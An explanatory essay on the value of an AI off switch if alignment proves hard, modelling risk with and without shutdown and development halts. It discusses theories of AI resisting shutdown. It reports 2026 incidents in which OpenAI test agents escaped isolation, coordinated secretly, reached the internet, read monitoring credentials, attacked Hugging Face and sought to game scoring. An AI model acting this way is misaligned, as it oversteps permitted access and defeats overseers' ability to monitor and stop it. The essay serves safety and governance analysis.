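# How much an AI off switch matters if alignment proves hard

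## The question and its terms

An AI off switch is the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop AI systems, or the development of new ones, on demand. It covers a company's access to its own servers, a regulator's power to issue an order and a treaty between states. Debate about it has revived as AI companies warn about their own products. A co-founder of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, told the BBC that kill switches may need to become mandatory, according to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an explainer from the news agency AFP. An off switch matters most if people fail to build advanced AI systems whose goals are safe. How much worse would humanity's prospects be if they failed and there were no off switch either?

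Suppose a developer discovers that its strongest model pursues goals nobody at the company intended. The engineers try to train the behaviour away and fail, or suspect they have only taught the model to hide it. They do not know how to fix the model.

Suppose the engineers can stop the model. They disconnect it from the computers it runs on, check that no copy is running elsewhere, secure its files and stop training its successor. Customers lose a service and the company loses money, perhaps a lot. The engineers still don't understand the flaw, and a competitor may be months away from building the same thing. But they can study the model while it is inactive, and they can warn the competitor.

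Suppose the company cannot shut the model down. Copies might be running on machines it does not control, or so many hospitals and public offices might rely on the model that nobody dares to cut it off. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, expects this second problem to grow as AI spreads through institutions, and told AFP that the costs of such a stop would be "enormous". The outcome then depends on things nobody chose, such as whether the model is capable enough to do lasting harm and whether its goals happen to leave room for people. It could still turn out fine, but the question is how much less likely that is than if the company could shut the model down.

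### The basic vocabulary

Alignment means giving an AI system goals and behaviour that are safe for people and match what its overseers intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and they add that the humans in question may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A definition that mentioned only the developer's intentions would count a model as aligned if it did exactly what its developer wanted but was dangerous to everyone else. A misaligned AI pursues goals its overseers did not intend and would reject. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is faulty rather than misaligned, and that is usually a smaller problem.

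Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change as developers release better models. A trained model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model.

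Weights and compute pose different problems for anyone trying to stop an AI system. Weights are data and easy to copy, but frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. As long as training needs that many chips, a government has something physical to look for.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This follows Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in Thorstad (2026), *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, though Bostrom refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to humans alone. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, counts extinction, a drastic fall in the human population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes the case in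 which AI systems hold political power over people who otherwise run their own lives. That case could qualify under Bostrom's definition if the arrangement were permanent and closed off most of humanity's potential. A catastrophe that killed millions would not be existential if the world recovered from it.

Losing control of an AI system also falls short of an existential catastrophe, though it may lead to one. Bengio and colleagues count the ability to halt a system as part of controlling it, and reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The developer in the second version of the case above may have lost control in this sense.

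### Three scales of off switch

Switching AI off can mean two things. A system shutdown stops particular AI systems that are already running, including all their copies. A development halt stops the training and deployment of frontier AI systems, in one company, one country or worldwide. The ability to do either may be present or absent at each of three scales, which are easy to confuse.

The smallest off switch is one that a developer uses to stop its own system. Papernot describes how whoever deployed an AI agent, meaning a program that can act on its own, can deny it the computing power it needs. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system that its operator fully controls, but thinks it becomes much more difficult once AI programs have permission to act on other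 software and machines. Even if the developer in the opening case shuts its model down perfectly, a rival with a similar model can carry on training. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS told AFP that there is "no single person who controls AI as a whole".

A government can reach further, because it can order every company on its territory to shut a system down or halt development. But the order doesn't supply the technical ability to carry it out, which the developer may lack. Papernot imagines someone using an AI system to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders would then have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, device by device. A government could have full legal authority over the company that built the system and still have no list of the devices. Its order also wouldn't bind a laboratory in another country, so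 it wouldn't amount to an international halt.

At the largest scale, states halt frontier development together. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, use "Off Switch" only at this scale, for the infrastructure that would let the world halt on demand. They call the global moratorium itself the "Halt". The distinction between having the ability and using it is worth keeping at every scale, since someone who opposes a halt today can consistently want the world to be able to call one. Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, drew a similar distinction before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to openparliament.ca's record, he said an off switch would mean being able to restrict AI development, deployment and diffusion if the political will appeared, rather than shutting down all AI development. He also said "We're not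 there yet" on the ability to make, verify and enforce such agreements.

A working treaty would not give anyone the smaller switches, either. If the major powers agreed to stop all frontier training and inspectors could verify it, a misaligned model that had escaped onto scattered private machines the year before would keep running there, on fewer chips than the inspectors look for. The treaty would still achieve a great deal by stopping the model's successors.

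### How hard is "hard"?

Alignment counts as hard if people cannot reliably achieve it in the time that normal development allows. The value of an off switch depends heavily on how much more time they would need, which this definition leaves open.

On the mildest reading of "alignment proves hard", alignment takes years longer than expected. For example, researchers might be on the right track but need another five years, while companies will build dangerous systems in two. The researchers would then be short of lead time, the time available for safety work before someone builds a more dangerous system. A three-year halt in development would close the gap. An off switch looks best in this case, because the halt only has to last for a limited period and researchers could expect to have a solution by the end of it.

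A harsher possibility is that alignment takes generations. Barnett and Scher come close to this, writing that the necessary understanding and assurance could take decades of dedicated research. A halt would then have to outlast the governments that agreed to it and the careers of the people who remember the reasons for it. It would also have to remain effective as chips and algorithms improve. A short halt would still help a little, but it would mostly delay the danger.

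Alignment may also be hard in the sense that it is impossible, at least for systems far more capable than people. Cappelen and colleagues do not claim this, but their discussion of how humanity could survive for a few thousand years shows what would be required if it were true. A ban on more powerful AI would have to be an equilibrium, meaning that the parties have no sufficient reason to leave it. Banning only systems more powerful than today's leaves a fuzzy line, so they also consider banning machine learning altogether and, most radically, programming languages. If people built the systems anyway, they would have to detect and disable every dangerous one. Cappelen and colleagues argue that arbitrarily powerful systems would require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, which people may be unable to build.

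Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide halt has a 2% chance of breaking down in any given year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then 0.98 to the power *n*, which is about 90% for five years, about 45% for forty years, and roughly one in 600 million for a thousand years. The constant 2% is crude and may understate the chance of a long halt, since a taboo might grow firmer with age. Cappelen and colleagues mention the taboo on human cloning as a hopeful parallel. Still, a switch that would very probably rescue humanity on the mildest reading could be close to useless as a permanent solution on the harshest, though it would still give more time to the people who live during the halt.

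### How much is "much worse"?

There are two ways to measure how much an off switch matters, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. The absolute difference is the risk of existential catastrophe without an off switch minus the risk with one, in percentage points. The relative difference is the first risk divided by the second. The numbers below are again invented.

| Risk with an off switch | Risk without one | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
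|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 3 times |
| 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 times |
| 80% | 95% | 15 points | about 1.2 times |

Losing the switch triples the risk in the first two rows, but the increase in percentage points is a hundred times larger in the second row than in the first. In the bottom row, which reflects a pessimist's view, the risk starts at 80% and can grow by at most a quarter before reaching 100%, so the multiple is small however valuable the switch is. The chance of survival in that row, however, falls from 20% to 5%, a loss of three quarters. Percentage points are usually the better guide for deciding how much effort an off switch deserves. The multiple is more useful for judging how much of the remaining danger the switch removes.

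All these figures assume that alignment is hard. For someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of that, the 20 points in the middle row amount to 5 points of overall risk, plus whatever a switch is worth if alignment turns out to be manageable.

### Turing's remark and the reply to it

The idea of an AI off switch is about as old as the computer. On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast a talk by Alan Turing, "Can Digital Computers Think?", in which he wondered where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. In a passage quoted by Gonçalves (2023) in *Irony with a Point*, Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He mentioned the power supply in passing while making a point about human pride, and did not examine whether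 turning it off would work. In another radio talk of the same period, he expected the machines to take control at some stage. Gonçalves reads both talks as satire with a serious purpose and thinks Turing believed such machines were possible.

Omohundro (2008) claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. The robot wouldn't need a survival instinct to do this. Omohundro (2009) explained in *AGI-08 Talk* that a robot plays no more chess once it is switched off, so by its own standards almost any action that keeps it running is better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized this by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

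*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports the view that an AI system has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The paper's own model describes conditions under which a machine would leave its switch alone. Thorstad argues that the opposing claim, that a system would have reason to resist even without such programming, needs further assumptions and much more evidence before it can support fears of existential catastrophe.

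### The five steps

That dispute is about whether a system will let people stop it, but other things also have to go right. First, someone has to discover that the model is misaligned, which the developer in the opening case already knew. The best chance of discovering this may be a warning shot, a harmful or nearly harmful event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. The incidents of 2026 are the obvious candidates. Next, someone with the authority to act has to decide to, probably while colleagues dispute the evidence and everyone can see the downsides of stopping. Then every copy of the system has to stop, wherever it is and whether or not the system has reasons to prevent this.

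After a successful system shutdown, frontier development has to stay halted, or another company or country will soon build a similar system. Someone also has to use the halt to learn how to align the next system or find another protection against it. Otherwise, when the halt ends, the same developer or a rival will face the original problem again.

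## Comparing the risk with and without an off switch

Nobody can observe the same history with and without an off switch, so comparing the risk of catastrophe has to rest on judgement. A model lets people judge each part of the question separately and then combine their answers. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, provides one. It suits this comparison because one of its parts, the ability to detect and disable dangerous systems, is close to an off switch, and another, a worldwide ban, would probably need one.

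### Four ways to survive

The model starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and Cappelen and colleagues see two ways each could be. AI systems may never become extremely powerful, because the science is too difficult (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). If they do, their goals may give them no reason to destroy humanity ("alignment"), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that have such a reason ("oversight").

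These four possibilities work as layers in a "Swiss cheese" model, a picture from accident prevention in which every safeguard has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. One working layer is enough to save humanity. A catastrophe therefore requires all four to fail, and its probability is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails, given that everything else has failed)

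Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, stopping at the first heads. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails.

Multiplying these probabilities doesn't assume that the safeguards are independent, because each figure is an estimate for a world in which the earlier layers have failed. Someone who thinks that a system hostile enough to defeat alignment would also be very hard to catch would give oversight a low chance of working. This adjustment is easy to forget, however. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that protections which look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions. For example, a ban and an emergency shutdown order both need a functioning government.

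Cappelen and colleagues fill in the model for five imaginary people. Each entry is the chance that a layer works if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
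| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, although Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, even though their opinions on any single layer differ by a factor of nine. There is no agreed way to settle such differences. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers dispute both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their key parameters. The table is therefore a poor guide to the actual risk, but it is useful for comparing how much risk the same person should expect with and without an off switch.

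### Taking the switch away

The comparison first sets everyone's chance of alignment to zero, to represent the case in which alignment proves hard. It then removes oversight to represent the loss of system shutdown, since people who can detect a dangerous system but can't disable it don't have oversight in the paper's sense. Finally, it removes the ban as well, on the assumption that states could not enforce one without the ability to call a development halt. Cappelen and colleagues do not do these calculations themselves, but the figures below are based on their numbers.

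| Risk if alignment fails | Oversight and ban both possible | No oversight | No oversight and no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Moderate optimist | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Alignment fan | 43% | 72% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 60% | 67% | 95% |
| Pessimist | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Without oversight, the alignment fan's risk rises by 29 percentage points, and with neither oversight nor a ban it reaches 90%, about twice its starting level. The moderate optimist's risk doubles with the loss of each protection, ending four times as high. The pessimist's risk increases by less than a quarter overall, because the pessimist expected little from oversight or a ban. The cultural plateau fan's risk barely changes without system shutdown but rises sharply without the ability to halt development. People who agree that an off switch matters can therefore disagree about which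 kind to build.

Cappelen and colleagues also calculate what is needed to keep the risk below 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together need at least a 75% chance. Without alignment, oversight alone would need to reach 75%, and only the strong optimist rates it above 50%.

The last column may be too bleak. The model defines alignment so broadly that systems with no interest in people, which left for space or spent their time on obscure mathematics, would count as aligned, although no developer intended that behavior. Setting the chance of alignment to zero therefore excludes the possibility of getting such a system by luck, which could happen even if alignment is hard. A ban might also last without inspectors or treaties if the taboo against building the banned systems were strong enough.

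Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects more generally that the four stories may not be the only ones. He imagines many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned and none overseen in any normal sense, where no system can take over because the others would stop it. If people overlook such possibilities, the model overestimates the risk, so Dung treats its result as an upper bound. In their published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and are happy to add a fifth story, but they doubt that the overestimate is very large. By contrast, Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no idea of the odds should expect a higher risk than the model might first seem to imply, because of how the layers are related.

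An extra chance of survival that doesn't depend on a switch lowers all the risks in a row by the same proportion. If that chance is 25%, the alignment fan's risks fall from 43%, 72% and 90% to about 32%, 54% and 68%. The gaps between them shrink by a quarter, but their ratios don't change. Disputes about missing survival stories therefore matter for how many percentage points of risk a switch removes, but much less for whether losing it doubles the risk.

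The table could also understate the value of a global switch. The figures for a ban don't assume that anyone knows alignment is failing. If that became widely known, governments might be much more willing to ban further development, and the ability to do so would be worth more.

### The chance that a switch works

All these figures follow the same rule. If *R* is the risk of catastrophe without an off switch, and *s* is the chance that a switch averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, then the risk with the switch is *R*(1 − *s*). Losing the switch adds *Rs* to the risk and multiplies it by 1/(1 − *s*).

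For the alignment fan, oversight has an *s* of 0.4, so losing it multiplies the risk by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Oversight and the ban together have an *s* of 1 − (0.8 × 0.6), or 0.52, so losing both roughly doubles the risk. As *s* rises, the multiple grows slowly at first and then very quickly. Losing a switch that works one time in ten multiplies the risk by about 1.1, losing one that works half the time doubles it, and losing one that works nine times in ten increases it tenfold. If humanity would be three times as likely to suffer a catastrophe without an off switch, the switch must work two times out of three.

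The chance that all five steps succeed, from noticing the danger to using the time gained, is *s*. It is easy to overestimate *s* by thinking of it as the reliability of a button. If each step's chance assumes that the previous steps succeeded, *s* is the product of the five chances. Here is what happens if all five steps are equally likely to succeed.

| Chance of success at each step | *s* | Losing the switch multiplies the risk by |
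|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 20 |
| 95% | 77% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 59% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.03 |

Five answers of 80% together imply that the whole effort will fail about two times out of three, which might surprise the person who gave them, because 80% sounds fairly confident.

Engineers can build a device that stops a system, but it covers only one of the five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, making the device perfect raises *s* from 33% to 41%. Sienicki and Sienicki draw a similar distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. When someone disconnects a model, other people and programs may already have acted on its outputs, and other instances of it may still be running. They conclude that a shutdown mechanism is most useful within a wider plan that identifies what needs to stop, who can authorise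 it, how the remaining components will respond, and which services must continue by other means.

The steps needn't be equally weak. If the chances are 90% for noticing the danger, 40% for deciding to act, 80% for stopping the system, 50% for keeping development halted and 70% for using the time well, the product is about 10%. A flawless device would raise it to less than 13%, whereas doubling the chance that someone decides to act would raise it to 20%. On these numbers, effort would be better spent on the decision to act than on improving the device. But without any device the product is zero, however good the other four steps are, so a device can be indispensable even if it adds little by itself.

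Multiplying the five chances is slightly too pessimistic, since a step can partly succeed. If a company stops a dangerous system and a rival builds another one two years later, humanity still gains two years. Some shutdowns also need fewer steps. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the underlying problem, and states could agree to halt development without waiting for a particular system to misbehave.

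In another way, the calculation overstates the switch's value, because it covers only one emergency. The switch only has to work once if the first successful shutdown leads to a lasting halt, but if development continues, it has to work for every dangerous system that follows. A switch that works nine times out of ten has only about a 35% chance of stopping ten such systems in a row.

### Small risks over long periods

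This is roughly why Cappelen and colleagues think oversight is unlikely to save humanity in the long run. They first argue that safety techniques depend on fallible parts, which they call bottlenecks. A human supervisor can miss something, a regulator can write a bad rule, and a programmer can make a mistake in the monitoring code. They say an operator could press a shutdown switch when an AI system attacks, but there will always be some chance that the switch fails.

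Small chances of failure add up over time, as they do with a halt that might break down in any given year. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total risk under 5% for three thousand years, the annual risk would have to stay below about one in 58,000. AI systems would presumably also become more capable, so a safeguard that was good enough for one generation of them might not be for the next.

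Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if more capable systems could help to make AI safer, safety and danger wouldn't increase at the same steady pace. Now and then a new ability would appear before anyone had a defence against it, and over a long enough time these dangerous periods would probably lead to a disaster. They also doubt that developers would ever stop at a safe point, because a company whose systems are perfectly safe still has good reason to build stronger ones, and it may find that giving up a little control brings a lot more power.

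The argument is serious, but its conclusion depends on how the risks behave over time. Risks accumulate only if each year brings a new chance of failure, and Cappelen and colleagues do add the condition that the risks are not perfectly correlated. Some risks don't accumulate. If there is a 1% chance that the switch's basic design is unsound, that chance is still 1% after a century. The annual risk may also fall. If it were 1% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would never exceed about 18%, however long humanity lasted. The total could stay limited even if the annual risk fluctuated, provided that the dangerous periods became milder or rarer quickly enough. Both optimists and pessimists about oversight need to justify their assumptions about whether that would happen.

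The argument from accumulation largely succeeds on the harshest reading of hard alignment, where an off switch has to last for thousands of years. On milder readings, the switch is needed for less time, so less risk accumulates. Over five years, an annual risk of 1% comes to about 5%, and an annual risk of 5% comes to about 23%, which is alarming but far from certain doom. Over sixty years, an annual risk of 1% comes to about 45%.

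Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges could also apply over shorter periods. This claim seems right for their worry that a new ability could outpace existing safeguards, which might happen next year. It is much less convincing for the accumulation of small risks, which takes time.

A temporary switch would also give researchers extra time, a benefit that the reworked table leaves out. That time would restore some of the chance in the alignment column, which the calculation set to zero. The amount would depend on what they could do with the time. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues add that if every survival story is going to fail, people should still prefer a later catastrophe to an earlier one.

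### When a safeguard removes the reason for a ban

The comparison so far assumes that removing one layer leaves the others unchanged. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case, "The Crucial Scenario", in which this is false. In 2030, a safety technology stops a very powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI development. Ten years later, companies release a stronger system that can get past the 2030 safety technology, and it destroys humanity. If the safety technology had failed in 2030, the loss of the city might have led to a ban in time to prevent this.

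On this view, a working safeguard breeds complacency, and much safety research has the hidden drawback of making a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues recommend more work on "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an accident, after it happens, to get dangerous research banned. They also see some reason to prefer rules that make companies pay for accidents afterwards over rules that require a licence before release, because licensing would prevent more of the accidents that could lead to a ban.

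The objection is relevant to off switches because the safety technology in the story could easily be one. If a company can always shut down a misbehaving system in time, the public may never see why anyone should stop building such systems. This raises the question of whether humanity could be better off without the switch.

In the four-layer model of system shutdown, let *a* be the chance of a ban without the safeguard, *b* the lower chance with it, and *o* the chance that the safeguard works when there is no ban. The safeguard reduces the overall risk whenever (1 − *b*)(1 − *o*) is smaller than 1 − *a*. At worst, complacency would make a ban impossible, so that *b* is zero. Even then, the safeguard would increase the risk only if *o* were less than *a*, meaning that it was less likely to work than a ban was to happen without it.

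The alignment fan gives a ban 20% and oversight 40%, so even if complacency eliminated the chance of a ban, the risk would be 54% with oversight, compared with 72% without it. The moderate optimist and the pessimist give both layers the same chance, so in that worst case oversight would leave their risk unchanged. The cultural plateau fan gives a ban 30% and oversight 10%, so oversight would increase the risk if it reduced the chance of a ban below about 22%. If it eliminated that chance, the risk would be 86% with oversight and 67% without.

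*AI Survival Stories* does not measure whether safeguards actually have this effect, and its historical examples are mixed. Cappelen and colleagues credit accidents with ending airship development and holding back nuclear power, but note that cars kill over a million people a year and keep getting bigger. They admit that preventing a given accident may barely change the chance of a ban, while still avoiding the harm it would have done.

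Cappelen and colleagues also think that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. This weakens their own scenario, because an AI system that almost destroys a city is a very clear near-accident. For it to lead to a ban, people would have to hear about it, which they might not if the company shut the system down quietly. They would also have to believe that the problem was hard to fix. Cappelen and colleagues expect people to blame human error or assume that engineers can correct the cause, and a smooth shutdown would make both reactions more tempting. This suggests that the complacency depends partly on secrecy, and that the public would lose less of the warning if companies had to report every emergency shutdown.

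In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh raises a moral problem with waiting for accidents. A regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will lead to a ban would be using the victims as a mere means to protect other people. If the regulator doesn't intend an accident, humanity has to rely on luck, because the accident must be severe enough to cause a ban but not so severe that it destroys humanity. In their response, Cappelen and colleagues say that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, and only want people to be ready to use the ones that happen. That defence is compatible with having an off switch, since a government can prepare to learn from accidents while doing its best to prevent them.

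Vredenburgh also doubts that every danger would come with a warning. Some risks build up as institutions come to depend on connected AI systems, much as banks gradually became fragile before the financial crisis while appearing to cope with ordinary shocks. In such cases there may be no early accident that could have led to a ban, so a safeguard that prevents accidents does little to make a ban less likely. But an off switch is also less useful against these risks, because there is no single system to shut down and no obvious moment to do it.

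According to Cappelen and colleagues, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over rapid automation could also provide the political support for a ban. If so, preventing an accident would do less to reduce the chance of a ban, since an accident wouldn't be the only route to one. Cappelen and colleagues are sceptical. They know of no good case in which worries about labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation in a whole domain, though they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also point out that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another.

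### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, make a broader case against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. It would be kinder to refuse, because she would then break a few bones rather than probably die.

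The argument about AI has the same structure. It assumes that a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen at some point. It also assumes that the more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome, and that safety measures delay that failure until AI is more powerful. The conclusion is that people shouldn't introduce the safety measures, since they shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject.

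They consider three kinds of reply:

- Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer with the same points about bottlenecks and fluctuations, and add that safety requires precision while harm doesn't. Hitting a bullseye gets harder as it shrinks, but a powerful system can do enormous damage without aiming at all.
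- Others accept that AI will fail and hope to limit the damage. The authors answer that these measures depend on equally fallible people and devices, and may themselves delay the first failure.
- A third group thinks the argument looks too narrowly at the first failure, since people might learn from it and prevent worse ones. The authors answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they will make each later climb worse as well.

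This argument may not fully apply to an off switch. It assumes that failure is certain, which is plausible over thousands of years but much less so over five, because risk accumulates over time. The comparison between a switch and chalk may also be a poor one. The authors discuss a climber who has handles fixed along the rock face, which make a fall less likely and which she can grab on the way down. They concede that climbing with handles could be a great idea, because the expected damage is smaller even though she gets higher. A system shutdown that could interrupt a failure in progress would work more like the handles.

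The argument is weaker still against a development halt. A halt stops the climber, and if she stops low enough, the chalk and the height of her eventual fall no longer matter. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give a halt some attention. They list humanity choosing not to build powerful AI systems among the replies that deserve more work, and they say their argument could support a ban on certain kinds of research or restrictions on hardware. In a footnote, they call the hope that one failure would end AI development for good somewhat naive, but admit that they have no decisive argument against it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, who had only skimmed the paper, complained that it overlooked a halt even though pausing or halting development is the main safety measure that some of the people most worried about AI are asking for.

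Even the ability to halt development could still add some risk, because a government that believes it can stop at any time may allow companies to build systems it would otherwise have forbidden. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne similarly suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more money, which could make a catastrophe happen sooner. They offer no evidence of how strong this effect is.

Complacency would cancel out the benefit of a switch if it multiplied the underlying danger by 1/(1 − *s*), the same factor by which losing the switch would otherwise multiply the risk. The danger would have to grow by about half if each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success, but only by about 3% if each has a 50% chance. An off switch is therefore most likely to do harm when people trust it and most of the steps needed to use it are weak.

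## Noticing the danger in time

To shut a system down, people have to know that something is wrong, which system is responsible and where it is running. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, and for about a week nobody put these facts together. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but didn't know whose it was, and OpenAI, which had caught its agents misbehaving weeks earlier, didn't know that they had attacked anyone.

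Companies already sell tools for stopping an agent once someone has identified it. The security firm CrowdStrike launched one in November. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security firm, said in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time".

### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sealed environments and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research later investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts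 about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The warning signs went back two months. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the first message on such a board to 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed the unauthorised access and the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the right evaluation and saw that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked an internal server offline, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to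 it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI therefore had evidence of a problem more than six weeks before the attack, but it was scattered. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI later found more evidence in the training records, which showed that the agents had increasingly probed beyond their tasks. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

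Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems within days, using AI to sort through its security data, and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Hugging Face first had to find a model it could use, because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack data. It ended up running an open-weight model on its own machines. Even after reconstructing the attack, it couldn't say which model had carried it out, or whether that model was open-weight or running on a company's servers.

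Which off switch could work depends on where the model runs, since a company can cut off a model on its own servers but not one that the attacker has downloaded. People who detect an attack therefore need to know which kind of model is behind it before they know whom to call.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, another alert revealed agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already done so, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably the attackers.

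Attribution took nine days from the start of the attack and depended partly on luck. A break-in that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face set off the alert on 19 July. The agents had also left credentials where OpenAI could find them. Both companies were willing to compare notes, but a more careful attacker might have left them no evidence to compare.

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Finding every copy took longer. By 23 July staff reported they had shut down everything involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still active. All of this was on infrastructure OpenAI controlled, and a system running on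 other people's machines would be harder to track down.

### From act to disclosure

The other known incidents of 2026 have less detailed timelines. Anthropic said its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Of the other incidents, one involved the Medicare portal, a government health insurance website, and another involved Google's Gemini model.

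| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Disclosure | Time from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face noticed by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 5 and 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government told on 10 September | 12 weeks |
| Anthropic's breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
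| Gemini | May | By September | Confirmed in September | 3 to 5 months |

The best-known incident also had the shortest delay, probably because the victim had a capable security team, which went public before the developer knew what had happened. Anthropic's admission and a similar one from Meta came in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which may have prompted companies to look for past incidents.

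We can judge these delays by comparing them with how quickly AI improves. A common measure of capability is task length, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) both estimate that task length doubles about every four months. The rate is uncertain because the best models have reached task lengths above 16 hours, where METR considers its own measurements unreliable.

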